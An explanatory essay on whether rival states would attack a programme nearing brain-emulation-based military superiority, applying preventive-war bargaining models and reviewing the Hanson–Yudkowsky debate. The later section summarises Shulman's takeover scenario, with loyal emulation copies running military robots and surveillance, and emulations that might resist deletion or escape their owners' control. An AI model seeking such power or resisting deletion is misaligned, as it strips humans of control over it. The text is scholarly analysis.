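# Would rivals attack a state close to military superiority through brain emulation?

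## Brain emulation, military superiority and preventive attack

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a computer model of a particular person's brain, called an emulation, that is detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. A state that did could in principle copy its best scientists like software, and might pull far ahead of every other state in research and then in weapons. Its rivals would have some warning, and they might wreck the programme while they still could. The questions are whether they would, and whether the prospect of such an attack makes the world safer or more dangerous. Below, the leader is the state close to working emulations, and a rival is a state that fears the leader's coming superiority.

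### What an emulation is and what it needs

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's programs by imitating the old machine's inner workings. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say that a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that causes them. They treat the brain as a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, after translating between the two systems' ways of recording a state.

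*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference matters in practice with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

A weapons programme would not need a perfect emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list levels of success ranging from a parts list of the brain to an emulation that counts as the same person as the original. The level that matters for military research is the one at which an emulation can do all the tasks of some normally human job. Whether the emulation is conscious is a serious moral question, but it has little bearing on what the emulation could design.

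In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with John Horgan, George Mason University economist Robin Hanson said that brain emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals.

The scan has to show individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Current methods destroy the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it up and image the pieces. Before imaging, they sometimes swell the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out the synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. The author worked out such figures with help from the AI model Claude and calls them rough, so they are best read as orders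 of magnitude.

Researchers have known for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days as the brain learns. Seeing a synapse in full detail means destroying the tissue, so nobody can observe the same synapse at that resolution before and after it changes. An emulation whose cell models lacked the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. An emulated physicist who could not remember earlier work would be of little use to a weapons laboratory.

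The LessWrong estimate is that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor built for AI data centres. The number depends more on memory than on arithmetic, because the machine has to hold the state of every synapse at once.

### From copied minds to military superiority

Training a weapons physicist or a codebreaker takes decades, and only a limited number of people in any country can do the work. A state with a working emulation of one could copy the file as many times as its computers could run. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy that copies whole teams at once and in which most emulations run much faster than humans. In *Robin Hanson*, a Future Thinkers podcast interview, he put the typical speed at roughly 1,000 times human speed, so a team could do a thousand years of work in one calendar year. If a state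 applied that work to missile defence, finding submarines, breaking into foreign networks or building better emulations, a lead of a year or two might become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate all others. The claims about copying and speed come from the literature on emulation. The step from faster research to armed superiority is an inference, and flight tests, factories and the training of troops could slow it, since none of them speeds up just because the designers think faster.

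The LessWrong post's figures suggest, by contrast, that one per cent of the world's AI chips would run too few emulations to give a rival reason to start a war. An emulator has to update every neuron about ten thousand times per second of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before the next step, which limits the speed to about five times human. The post assumes about 20,000 chips per emulation and a world stock of AI chips equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that stock would run 50 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of about 250 researchers. Each hour of that work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional.

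These two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because Hanson describes a settled economy in which emulations have become cheap, while the post concerns the first emulations, on hardware much like today's. A rival would have to guess how long the transition takes, which the post leaves open. It cites an estimate that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about a thousandth of the computing needed for a detailed biological model. If emulations ever needed that little, the same one per cent of chips would run 50,000 of them. The argument for military superiority therefore depends on what emulations will cost to run, which nobody knows.

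### Where the technology stands in late 2026

In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* that they had simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which is far too coarse to show single neurons, and to save memory the program regenerates synapses by rule when it needs them. The simulation is not an emulation of a human brain, because its individual connections match no real person's and do not change with experience.

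Scanning is much further behind than computing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, around a millionth of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Complete maps exist for the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons for nearly four decades, but no one has yet emulated it faithfully.

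Claims of success are already exaggerated. In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly and claimed that an "uploaded" fly brain was steering it. Eon's head of engineering conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the product is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Two weeks after the video, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a preprint in which a model of a *worm's* nervous system, after training by trial and error, makes a virtual fly's body walk. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. A government judging a competitor's progress from announcements like Eon's could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

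People in the field expect human brain emulation to take decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the writers of the 2025 report, calls it plausible within the next few decades but rules out the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same forecast. *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that emulations of simple animals would very likely come first and give society some notice, so rivals would have notice too.

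Artificial intelligence is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies sell AI models that draft a short memo for a few cents, while the first emulations, on the LessWrong figures, would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and work aimed specifically at emulation probably gets some tens of millions a year. The LessWrong post predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, within twenty years and probably within five to ten, well before anyone emulates a human. If that is right, the leader and its rivals would already have cheaper AGI when the leader's emulations arrived, and the emulations would add little to its power.

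This objection is strong, and it narrows the circumstances in which a rival would have reason to attack an emulation programme in particular. A rival might have such a reason if states had agreed to halt advanced AI but not emulation, or if AI research had stalled. A third possibility is that AGI speeds up the neuroscience. The post estimates that emulation would then follow AGI by somewhat over a year, or by about six months if everything goes right, but a rival would presumably have been frightened of the AI first.

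### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state makes a preemptive attack when it believes an enemy is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when it does not foresee an attack soon but expects the balance of power to shift against it, and prefers to fight before that happens. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are a standard example of preemption, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive.

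A rival's attack on an emulation programme would nearly always be preventive, since a laboratory that slices and images brains poses no immediate threat. The rival would be acting on a forecast that the emulation will work, that copies will become cheap, that the research will yield weapons, and that the leader will use them or blackmail others with them. Doubt about any of these is a reason to wait. But if emulations ran as fast as Hanson supposes, perhaps only months would separate the first working copy from a usable weapon. A rival might then respond to the first running emulations much as it would to preparations for an imminent attack, which could make it harder to distinguish a preventive attack from a pre-emptive one. If emulations ran at five times human speed, the rival would have far longer to decide.

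Attacks also differ in their means. Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a programme, by cyber or physical means, short of open military attack, such as malware that corrupts the scan data or a fire in the microscope hall. In an open attack, a state uses aircraft or missiles and expects the world to know it was responsible. Sabotage is less risky because a victim who cannot prove who did it, or prefers not to, can avoid retaliating. But it may delay the programme by only a few months, and the saboteur may never learn how long the delay was. An air raid that no government admits to falls between the two. Rivals might well be willing to use malware against a programme but not missiles.

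The leader might also attack once its emulations work, striking a rival's programme to remain the only state that has them. Some Americans urged such an attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. A leader in this position would already have the advantage, whereas a rival that attacks to prevent superiority may be facing a state no stronger than itself, or even weaker. Each danger increases the other, because a rival that expects the leader to attack its laboratories later has more reason to attack now. A leader that sees the rival preparing to attack may then strike first, which would be preemption in the strict sense.

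### What counts as evidence

Whether rivals would attack is a separate question from whether the threat of attack is stabilising. A threat may work so well that nobody ever carries it out, because the leader slows down or lets inspectors in. But the same threat might push the leader to hide its laboratories and hurry, which would make the world more dangerous even if nobody attacked. The absence of attacks would therefore not show that the threat had been stabilising.

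Hardly anyone has written on either question with emulation in mind. The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deliberately set aside social and economic consequences, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out ethical and social matters. Hanson told Horgan that he was "the first and mostly the only person" to analyse the social consequences of emulations carefully. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody working full time even on whether people should be working on emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, come closer than most. They conclude that emulation is more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing power is easy to steal. Computer security also matters because a rival that can break into the leader's machines may prefer to copy the emulations rather than destroy them.

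Most of the evidence comes from related subjects. Political scientists have modelled when a state in relative decline prefers to fight now rather than wait until it is weaker, and these models apply to emulation where their assumptions hold. Writers on emulation have sketched scenarios, a few of which involve violence. States have bombed or sabotaged some rival nuclear programmes and left others alone, so researchers can compare the cases statistically. Survey researchers have also asked people whether they would support a strike. The physical features of scanning sites and data centres limit what a raid could achieve. The most recent material is the debate over mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

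All of the nuclear and AI evidence needs adjusting before it is applied to emulation. A bombed enrichment plant can take years to rebuild, whereas a finished brain scan is data, and the leading state could keep copies of it in a dozen countries.

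## When an expected shift in power makes war rational

War destroys things that both sides want. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on something close to that outcome beforehand and save the lives and the money. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore argues that an explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from finding a deal that both would prefer, and not only that a state expects to gain from fighting.

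In his example, two players have to split $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

The same reasoning applies in general. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the stake. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − c_A to war, and B accepts any division that gives A less than p + c_B. The gap between those two figures, the bargaining range, exists whenever war is costly. Fearon's result requires three assumptions: that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries, and that the states can divide the stake or make up the difference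 with money or other concessions.

### The promise a rising state cannot keep

A state that is growing stronger has good reason to appease a rival that could still beat it, by offering concessions now and promising restraint later. But once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding better terms, and no authority above states can hold it to the old ones. The rival foresees this and discounts the promise. Fearon argues that this commitment problem, rather than the growth in power itself, makes preventive war rational.

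Fearon's main example is the First World War. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would back the Slavs in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard, but Austria could not have enforced that promise once Russia had rearmed. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

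### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, the leader and the rival dispute something that yields 1 unit of benefit per period. A benefit that arrives one period later counts for 0.9 as much, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In a war, each side loses 2 units and the winner keeps the stake for good. The rival's chance of winning now is 0.5, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each side. If they split the stake evenly forever, each would get 5.

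Now suppose the rival expects the leader's emulations to cut its chance of winning to 0.1 from the next period on. A war at that point would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 to the rival, so it would not fight even if the leader took everything. The leader can therefore credibly offer at most the whole stake for the present period, worth 1. It could promise half of the stake in every later period, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. Waiting is worth 1 to the rival and fighting now is worth 3, so the rival attacks, although both sides would have preferred the even split.

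For other values of the rival's later chance of winning, p, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10p − 2) to the rival, where "max" turns a negative result into zero. Peace returns if p is at least about 0.42, because the leader can then make up for the rival's loss of strength by handing over the whole stake for one period. If p is 0.1, peace returns only if war costs the rival at least 4.

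Fearon's condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor (0.9 above), p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later, and c_B is the declining state's cost of war. The formula applies as long as the stronger state's later demand is less than the whole stake. With the numbers above, it gives the same threshold of 0.42.

As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. The rival in this example attacks for that reason, not because it expects the leader to invade. It need not misjudge the leader or think it wicked, since any leader would be tempted to use its new bargaining power. Assurances of good intentions would therefore do little to calm the rival.

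### How fast power shifts, and who sets the terms

The example assumes that the leader, once stronger, dictates the terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works through a version in which the declining state makes the offers. After the shift, the leader would accept what it could get by fighting, which is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the rival would keep the remaining 3. Waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, more than the 3 it could get from war, so it would not attack. The rival would attack only if war cost each side less than about 1.6.

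Powell's general condition covers many kinds of conflict, from coups to wars between states:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ is what the declining state could secure by fighting, t is the present period, and B is the value of everything in dispute. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the surplus the states save by not fighting. When the shift is larger than the surplus, no credible offer can prevent a war. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the surplus is 10 − 6 = 4, so war is not certain and depends on who sets the terms.

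The condition compares the surplus with the shift in a *single* period, so a slow decline is much less dangerous than a sudden one. If the rival's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 by no more than seven percentage points a period, even a leader that set the terms could concede enough in every period to keep the rival from attacking. War would be avoided even though the total shift was as large as before.

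The more destructive a war would be, the larger the expected shift in power must be to make it rational. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the stake and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the stake, and 100 points, which no fall can exceed, for a war that destroys half. Two states with large nuclear arsenals might well destroy half of what they were fighting over, so a rival in that position would look for a less destructive option than war.

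### Preventing the shift or only delaying it

In these models a war settles the dispute permanently, but a raid on a laboratory might only delay the shift in power. Suppose the rival now holds half of the stake and would hold nothing after the shift. An attack that prevented the shift permanently would preserve 0.5 per period, which is worth 5 in total. An attack that delayed it by two periods would preserve only 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If attacking meant losses of 2, the second attack would leave the rival worse off, and the delay would have to last at least five periods for the attack to be worthwhile.

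If the rival lost only 0.5 by carrying out sabotage, even a two-period delay would make it worthwhile, and the rival could do it again. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, similarly note that a limited attack is presumably less destructive than a full war but may have to be repeated, so the choice between them depends on which is more cost-effective. The sums above leave out what the rival might do with the time it gained, such as finishing emulations of its own.

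### What the rival does not know

Bas and Coe drop the assumption made so far that the rival knows exactly what is coming. In their model, two states bargain while a new military technology spreads by chance, and either may acquire it in any period. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable.

In the same example, suppose the leader's programme has a chance q of succeeding in each period, and the rival can still attack in the next period if the programme has not succeeded. If the leader concedes no more than it must, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q) to the rival. This exceeds the 3 from attacking now if q is below about 0.26. The rival would therefore wait if it put the chance of success at one in ten, but attack at one in three.

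The rival's choice also depends on how long the leader's superiority would last. If it lasted only two periods before the rival caught up, and the leader did not use them to finish the rival off, waiting would be worth about 3.2 and the rival would hold back. If it lasted three periods, waiting would be worth just under 3 and the rival would attack.

States that already have a new weapon may also attack to keep others from getting it. Bas and Coe give the example of the Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century, in which Māori tribes with newly acquired guns set out to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. In their model, war can break out whether neither side, one side or both sides have the technology, and expecting a later war makes an earlier one more likely.

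*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that is developing nuclear weapons and a rival that observes its progress imperfectly. If they reach no deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. It may wait too long and be surprised by the weapons, or attack a programme that was further from success than it thought. In the appendix, Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs once the weapons exist, because the rival then prefers to concede what the new balance of power requires. The rival must therefore decide when to attack without knowing how soon it will lose the chance.

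A state can also hide the decision to build weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014) find in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when everyone can see the decision, because the threat of a preventive war deters it. If the other side cannot see it, a state may be tempted to build the weapons and present them as a fait accompli. The other side knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. David Lake, replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, considers the key innovation to be the delay between investing in weapons and gaining strength from them, because it gives the other side time to attack.

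In the example, a leader that holds half of the stake and never builds gets 5. If it builds in secret and nobody notices, it gets 0.5 now and the whole stake from the next period on, for a total of 9.5. If the rival finds out and attacks, the leader gets 3. The leader therefore does better on average by building in secret if it thinks its chance of escaping notice is more than about 31 per cent.

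Better intelligence ought to help, and Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, examine how much. In their model, one nation wants a bomb and decides whether to build it. It can open its facilities to full inspection, but only it knows whether inspection would do it much harm or little. If it refuses, a second nation must decide whether to attack based on an imperfect intelligence report. The second nation is more willing to attack when its intelligence is less accurate. Even with a correct report, though, it may attack a nation that has built nothing but refused inspection. In a later model, from *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), the first nation can also interfere with the signal its enemy receives.

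Better information makes a government less likely to fight only if what it learns is reassuring. Powell gives the example of Britain, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. By 1939 it was surer, and had concluded that he wanted more than it was willing to grant. A rival that learned for certain that the leading state's emulations were about to work would be in a similar position.

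### Whether emulation fits the models

Fearon, Powell and the others wrote about territory, armies and nuclear weapons, so applying their models to emulation is an inference. The closest published applications are to AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply a set of preventive-war variables to AGI and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from Fearon's paper and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

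Whether emulation could make war rational depends first on how large a shift in power it would cause. The first emulations would probably be too few and too costly to change anyone's chance of winning a war. If they became a thousand times cheaper, the rival would have much more to fear. Even then, a rival with nuclear missiles on submarines would not be left with nothing until the leader could stop those missiles.

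The speed of the shift is harder to judge. If emulations ran at five times human speed, the rival's position might worsen over years, which would leave time for concessions. In the models, gradual shifts of this kind need not end in war. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, the danger would depend on whether factories could keep up.

Emulation also lacks an obvious military threshold. The political scientist Jack Levy observes that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke a preventive response when they cross such a threshold, and that nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The first emulation able to hold down a job would be a scientific landmark but not a weapon. A rival government might struggle to persuade its own generals to strike at that point, and by the time the danger was plain, it might be too late to strike.

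The leader's superiority might be brief if the rival could steal a working emulation or learn from the leader's success which methods worked. Bas and Coe assume that a technology becomes at least as easy to acquire once another state has it, partly because of espionage. By the durability calculation above, weak security would then make an attack less attractive. Eckersley and Sandberg's concern about stolen computing power suggests the opposite, so the effect of poor computer security on the risk of war is unclear.

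The visible parts of an emulation programme reveal little about how close it is to success. Satellites and purchasing records might show a hall with thousands of microscopes, but the chips that run emulations would look much like those of any AI company. The still-missing knowledge of how synapses change as the brain learns would exist only as data and code. A rival following Bas and Coe's strategy of waiting until success seemed imminent would struggle to tell when that was. Attacking early, during scanning, might be safer, but the rival would then know least about whether the emulations would ever work.

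Inspection could help, but the leader would have reason to refuse it even if its aims were purely medical, because inspectors who examined the scans and cell models closely enough to rule out military use could also copy them. In the terms of Jelnov and colleagues, the leader's cost of inspection would be high, so the rival would learn little about its intentions from a refusal.

Emulation differs most from older weapons in how easily the leader could share it. Fearon points out that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some sources of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. Bas and Coe leave such transfers out of their model because they argue that, for an important weapon, the transfers would have to be large enough to threaten the giver's existence. That argument applies to territory, but a leader that shares a copy of a file loses only its lead. In the example,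 a leader that gave the rival the same emulations at the same time would preserve the balance of power and get 5, compared with 3 from a war.

Giving the rival a copy of the emulation would face practical obstacles, however. The rival would need about 20,000 chips to run each copy, and it would have to trust that the file was complete and had no hidden faults. The emulation would be a copy of a particular person, perhaps one of the leader's scientists, and might refuse to work for a foreign government. A rival with more chips than the leader could also overtake it. Powell shows that states can trade away strategic assets peacefully when each small concession shifts power only slightly, but that a concession that shifts power abruptly can cause the war it was meant to avoid. Handing over a working emulation would shift power abruptly. Giving the rival a growing number of hours on emulations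 run by the leader would shift it gradually, but the leader could cut off access once it was strong enough.

Timing also makes a deal harder. In another paper on nuclear negotiations, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down the early deal and continue its programme. If this holds for emulation, the leader would be most willing to share at about the time the rival was most willing to attack.

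## What writers on brain emulation have said about conflict

The bargaining models take the size and speed of a shift in power as given. Writers on emulation disagree about both. On conflict, they have written mostly about whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and much less about what other states would do to stop it.

The fullest argument took place on blogs in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints it with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that an AI able to improve itself might overtake the rest of the world very quickly, which the debaters called "foom". Hanson doubted this and tested the idea on brain emulation because he understood that kind of machine intelligence best.

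### How far ahead one project could get

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a one per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes. When one group made a sane and cooperative emulation, the news would draw enormous investment. Hanson cannot imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thinks competitors could soon copy the successful method, and he finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He grants at most that a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

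He reasons that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which leak from one group to another. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse in 1968, lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything.

Shulman imagines a state that develops emulation the way the United States built the atomic bomb. It scans only able and loyal people, tests the loyalty of their copies, and restores them from old data when their values drift. The emulations run military robots, watch the population and improve their own software. They then extend the state's control over the rest of the planet. No human organisation could be both as large and as united, because the emulations would all start as copies of a few trusted people.

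His post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" gives the mechanism. Let s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, counted in researcher-years, h the amount of computing hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

because h × e is the number of researchers at work, and e rises as knowledge accumulates. If e rose in proportion to s, for example, knowledge would double at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware would cut each interval to a tenth. If improvements became harder to find, e would rise more slowly and growth would fall behind that pace. A project that suddenly received far more hardware could still turn modest progress into an explosion, and Shulman thinks a government could provide it by handing over a large share of the country's server farms. That would be enough, he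 says, for many millions of copies at human speed.

The explosion Shulman describes begins when an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. The LessWrong estimate of running costs implies that emulations would first have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper. Even then, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could do the work of only about a million people. Running many millions of copies in one country would take several times as many chips or much better software. The explosion might therefore come well after the first working emulation, unless hardware had already become far cheaper.

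Hanson replied that an advantage in making emulations does not give a project an advantage in making *cheaper* ones. Using an emulation for its own research costs the project the rent it could have earned, and anyone else with money can invest in research too. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to turn money into cheap researchers, while everyone else would have to hire people. Hanson's point is sound for firms, but a government that wanted military superiority would probably not care about the rent. Shulman also doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

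Hanson and Shulman also disagree about whether copies of one person would work together. Hanson notes that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he expects profit-seeking firms to scan people for their sanity and earning power, not for fanatical loyalty. "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", by Shulman, uses Hanson's own scenario, in which competition drives the wages of emulations down to the cost of running them and whole groups of copies face deletion whenever a better-trained group can do their jobs. Shulman argues that if the copies accepted this peacefully, their owners could control them well enough to use them to take over the world, and that if they resisted, the owners would probably lose their wealth. A rival state would have reason to worry in either case, since the leading state would have an obedient workforce or one that might escape its control.

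Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. According to Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala's summary on LessWrong, such groups would have an advantage mostly because emulations are easy to copy and individuals with useful traits are easy to preserve. Shulman thinks these groups might override human values but might also help solve global coordination problems. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats the paper as support for the view, which he disputes, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

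If Hanson is right about the length of the lead, a rival might do better to copy the leader than to attack it. But a year is a short lead only if emulations run at something like human speed, and Hanson has since called a thousandfold speed typical. Yudkowsky gave a more extreme case in which advanced nanotechnology already exists, and a state only one day ahead could use it to speed up its emulations a hundred thousand times within an hour. At that speed, an emulation could do more than 270 years of work in a day. The first emulations would probably run much more slowly, but the length of the lead matters less than how much work the leader's emulations can do in that time.

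The leader's ability to keep secrets also matters. Shulman points out that the Manhattan Project lost secrets to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, while counterintelligence against the Nazis was more successful. A state that scanned only committed nationalists might lose fewer secrets through its emulations than Hanson supposes, though its human engineers could still leak them.

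### Who attacks whom

The 2008 posts on emulation mention attacks several times, but nobody analyzes a rival's decision to attack the leader. Hanson says in passing that the leading project might hire "assassins or governments" to slow its competition, which would be sabotage by the leader.

Shulman briefly considers a foreign attack on the leading state, but he treats the leader as safe because an attack "would mean a nuclear war (as it would today)". He does not discuss sabotage, though a threat of nuclear retaliation is much less credible against malware or arson than against bombers.

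Shulman's scenario also gives the rival a strong motive to attack. He expects states that can safely disarm all others to do so, and to limit killing mostly to what is needed to stop anyone else from developing the same capabilities. A rival that believed this would have to choose between risking nuclear war now and being disarmed later. Shulman does not ask which it would choose. He wants states to avoid the choice through treaties backed by inspection, and the only alternative he sees is trusting the motives of whoever is ahead.

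Miller's post "Billion Dollar Bots" describes a slower race. The first emulation might cost hundreds of millions of dollars in rented computing and take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. But everyone would expect the price to fall, and Miller suspects governments would then spend trillions on competing programmes. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly to make sure emulations were safe, yet each would gain by racing, whatever the other did. He hopes the United States will be so far ahead that China does not try. When Hanson objected that there need not be a race to win, Miller suggested asking what the mathematician John von Neumann would do, since von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

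In all of these cases except the one in Shulman's half-sentence, the stronger side attacks. Tomasik (2013) similarly suggests, in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, that a country that led the world in nanoweapons would have an incentive to attack everyone else before its lead disappeared. These writers see most clearly the danger that a leader will attack to stay ahead.

Tomasik thinks that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world, but he expects governments to respond by racing to build it. He quotes a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers recalls discussing advanced AI at West Point, the US military academy. Chalmers was asked whether the American military might try to prevent its creation. The consensus among cadets and staff was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This is a single anecdote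 about AI rather than emulation, and the question seems to have concerned AI developed in the United States. But the cadets and staff apparently favoured outrunning a foreign programme, and they might respond to emulation in the same way.

It is less clear how much rivals would know about one another. Tomasik thinks government surveillance will make it harder for private developers to stay hidden, and on surveillance he cites *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2009 paper by Shulman and Stuart Armstrong. He also reports an argument from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, and adds that they would not share advances in capability either. If emulation projects behaved the same way, a race would slow everyone down and leave each government unsure how far the others had got.

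Hanson answered Shulman and Miller in "Total Tech Wars". He says a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes that it does. If one state treats emulation as a battle it must win, it will refuse to share anything and will turn its gains into weapons, and the others will have to do the same. He admits that a state might be forced to treat emulation this way if it had enough reason to think that powerful others did. But he regards peaceful trade as the normal way for new technology to spread, and warns that careless talk of war could help cause one.

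Expectations matter, but changing them may not be enough, because in the bargaining models a rival can have reason to attack even if it doesn't think of emulation as a war. Hanson also observes that a big new technology makes outcomes more variable, which gives hope to states that are behind and frightens those that are ahead. A dominant power might therefore be more alarmed by a weaker country's emulation programme than a weak state would be by a strong country's, and it would also be better able to attack.

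Hanson challenges anyone who expects war over emulation to explain why emulation differs from other big technologies. One possible answer is that it would shift power faster, and he concedes that the shift would be sudden under some conditions.

### Which requirement comes last

A brain emulation project needs cheap computers, detailed brain scans and cell models, and its effect on other states depends on which of these it gets last.

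Hanson's post describes a smooth transition if cheap computing is the last of the required technologies to arrive. The scans and cell models already work, but running an emulation costs more than employing a person, so emulated workers replace human ones gradually as computing gets cheaper. If the first emulation cost $40,000 an hour, the high end of the LessWrong estimate, and the cost of computing halved every two years, the price would take about 15 years to fall to the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs. Other governments would have most of that time to start programmes of their own or bargain over the leader's. A rival would have many chances to attack but little reason to do so in any particular year, because it would lose little by waiting another year.

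That reassuring picture assumes that the price falls no faster than hardware improves. In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson himself expects engineers to find "several orders of magnitude" of efficiency gains early and easily, because the first emulation would copy the brain in more detail than it needed. Two orders of magnitude would cut the price from $40,000 to $400, perhaps within a year or two. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such gains without understanding how the brain's software works. If Hanson is right, the warning could shrink from 15 years to a few, even if computers are the last of the required technologies to arrive.

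If cell models are the last part of brain emulation to be completed, the computers needed to run them will already be available and cheap. Suppose the models take 30 years to complete and the cost of computing halves only every three years. An hour of computing for one emulation, which costs $40,000 now, would then cost about $40. As soon as the models worked, the leader could run as many emulations as it had computers for, each at a fifth of the price of a human professional. Hanson accepts that a group that suddenly made this last breakthrough could gain enormous wealth, and that it might seek overwhelming military superiority if it believed it was in a total war.

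The rival would then have a strong motive to attack but a poor opportunity. It could not watch the models being finished, so it would have to attack years earlier, based on a guess. A working mouse emulation would give it some warning by showing that most of the cell models were right.

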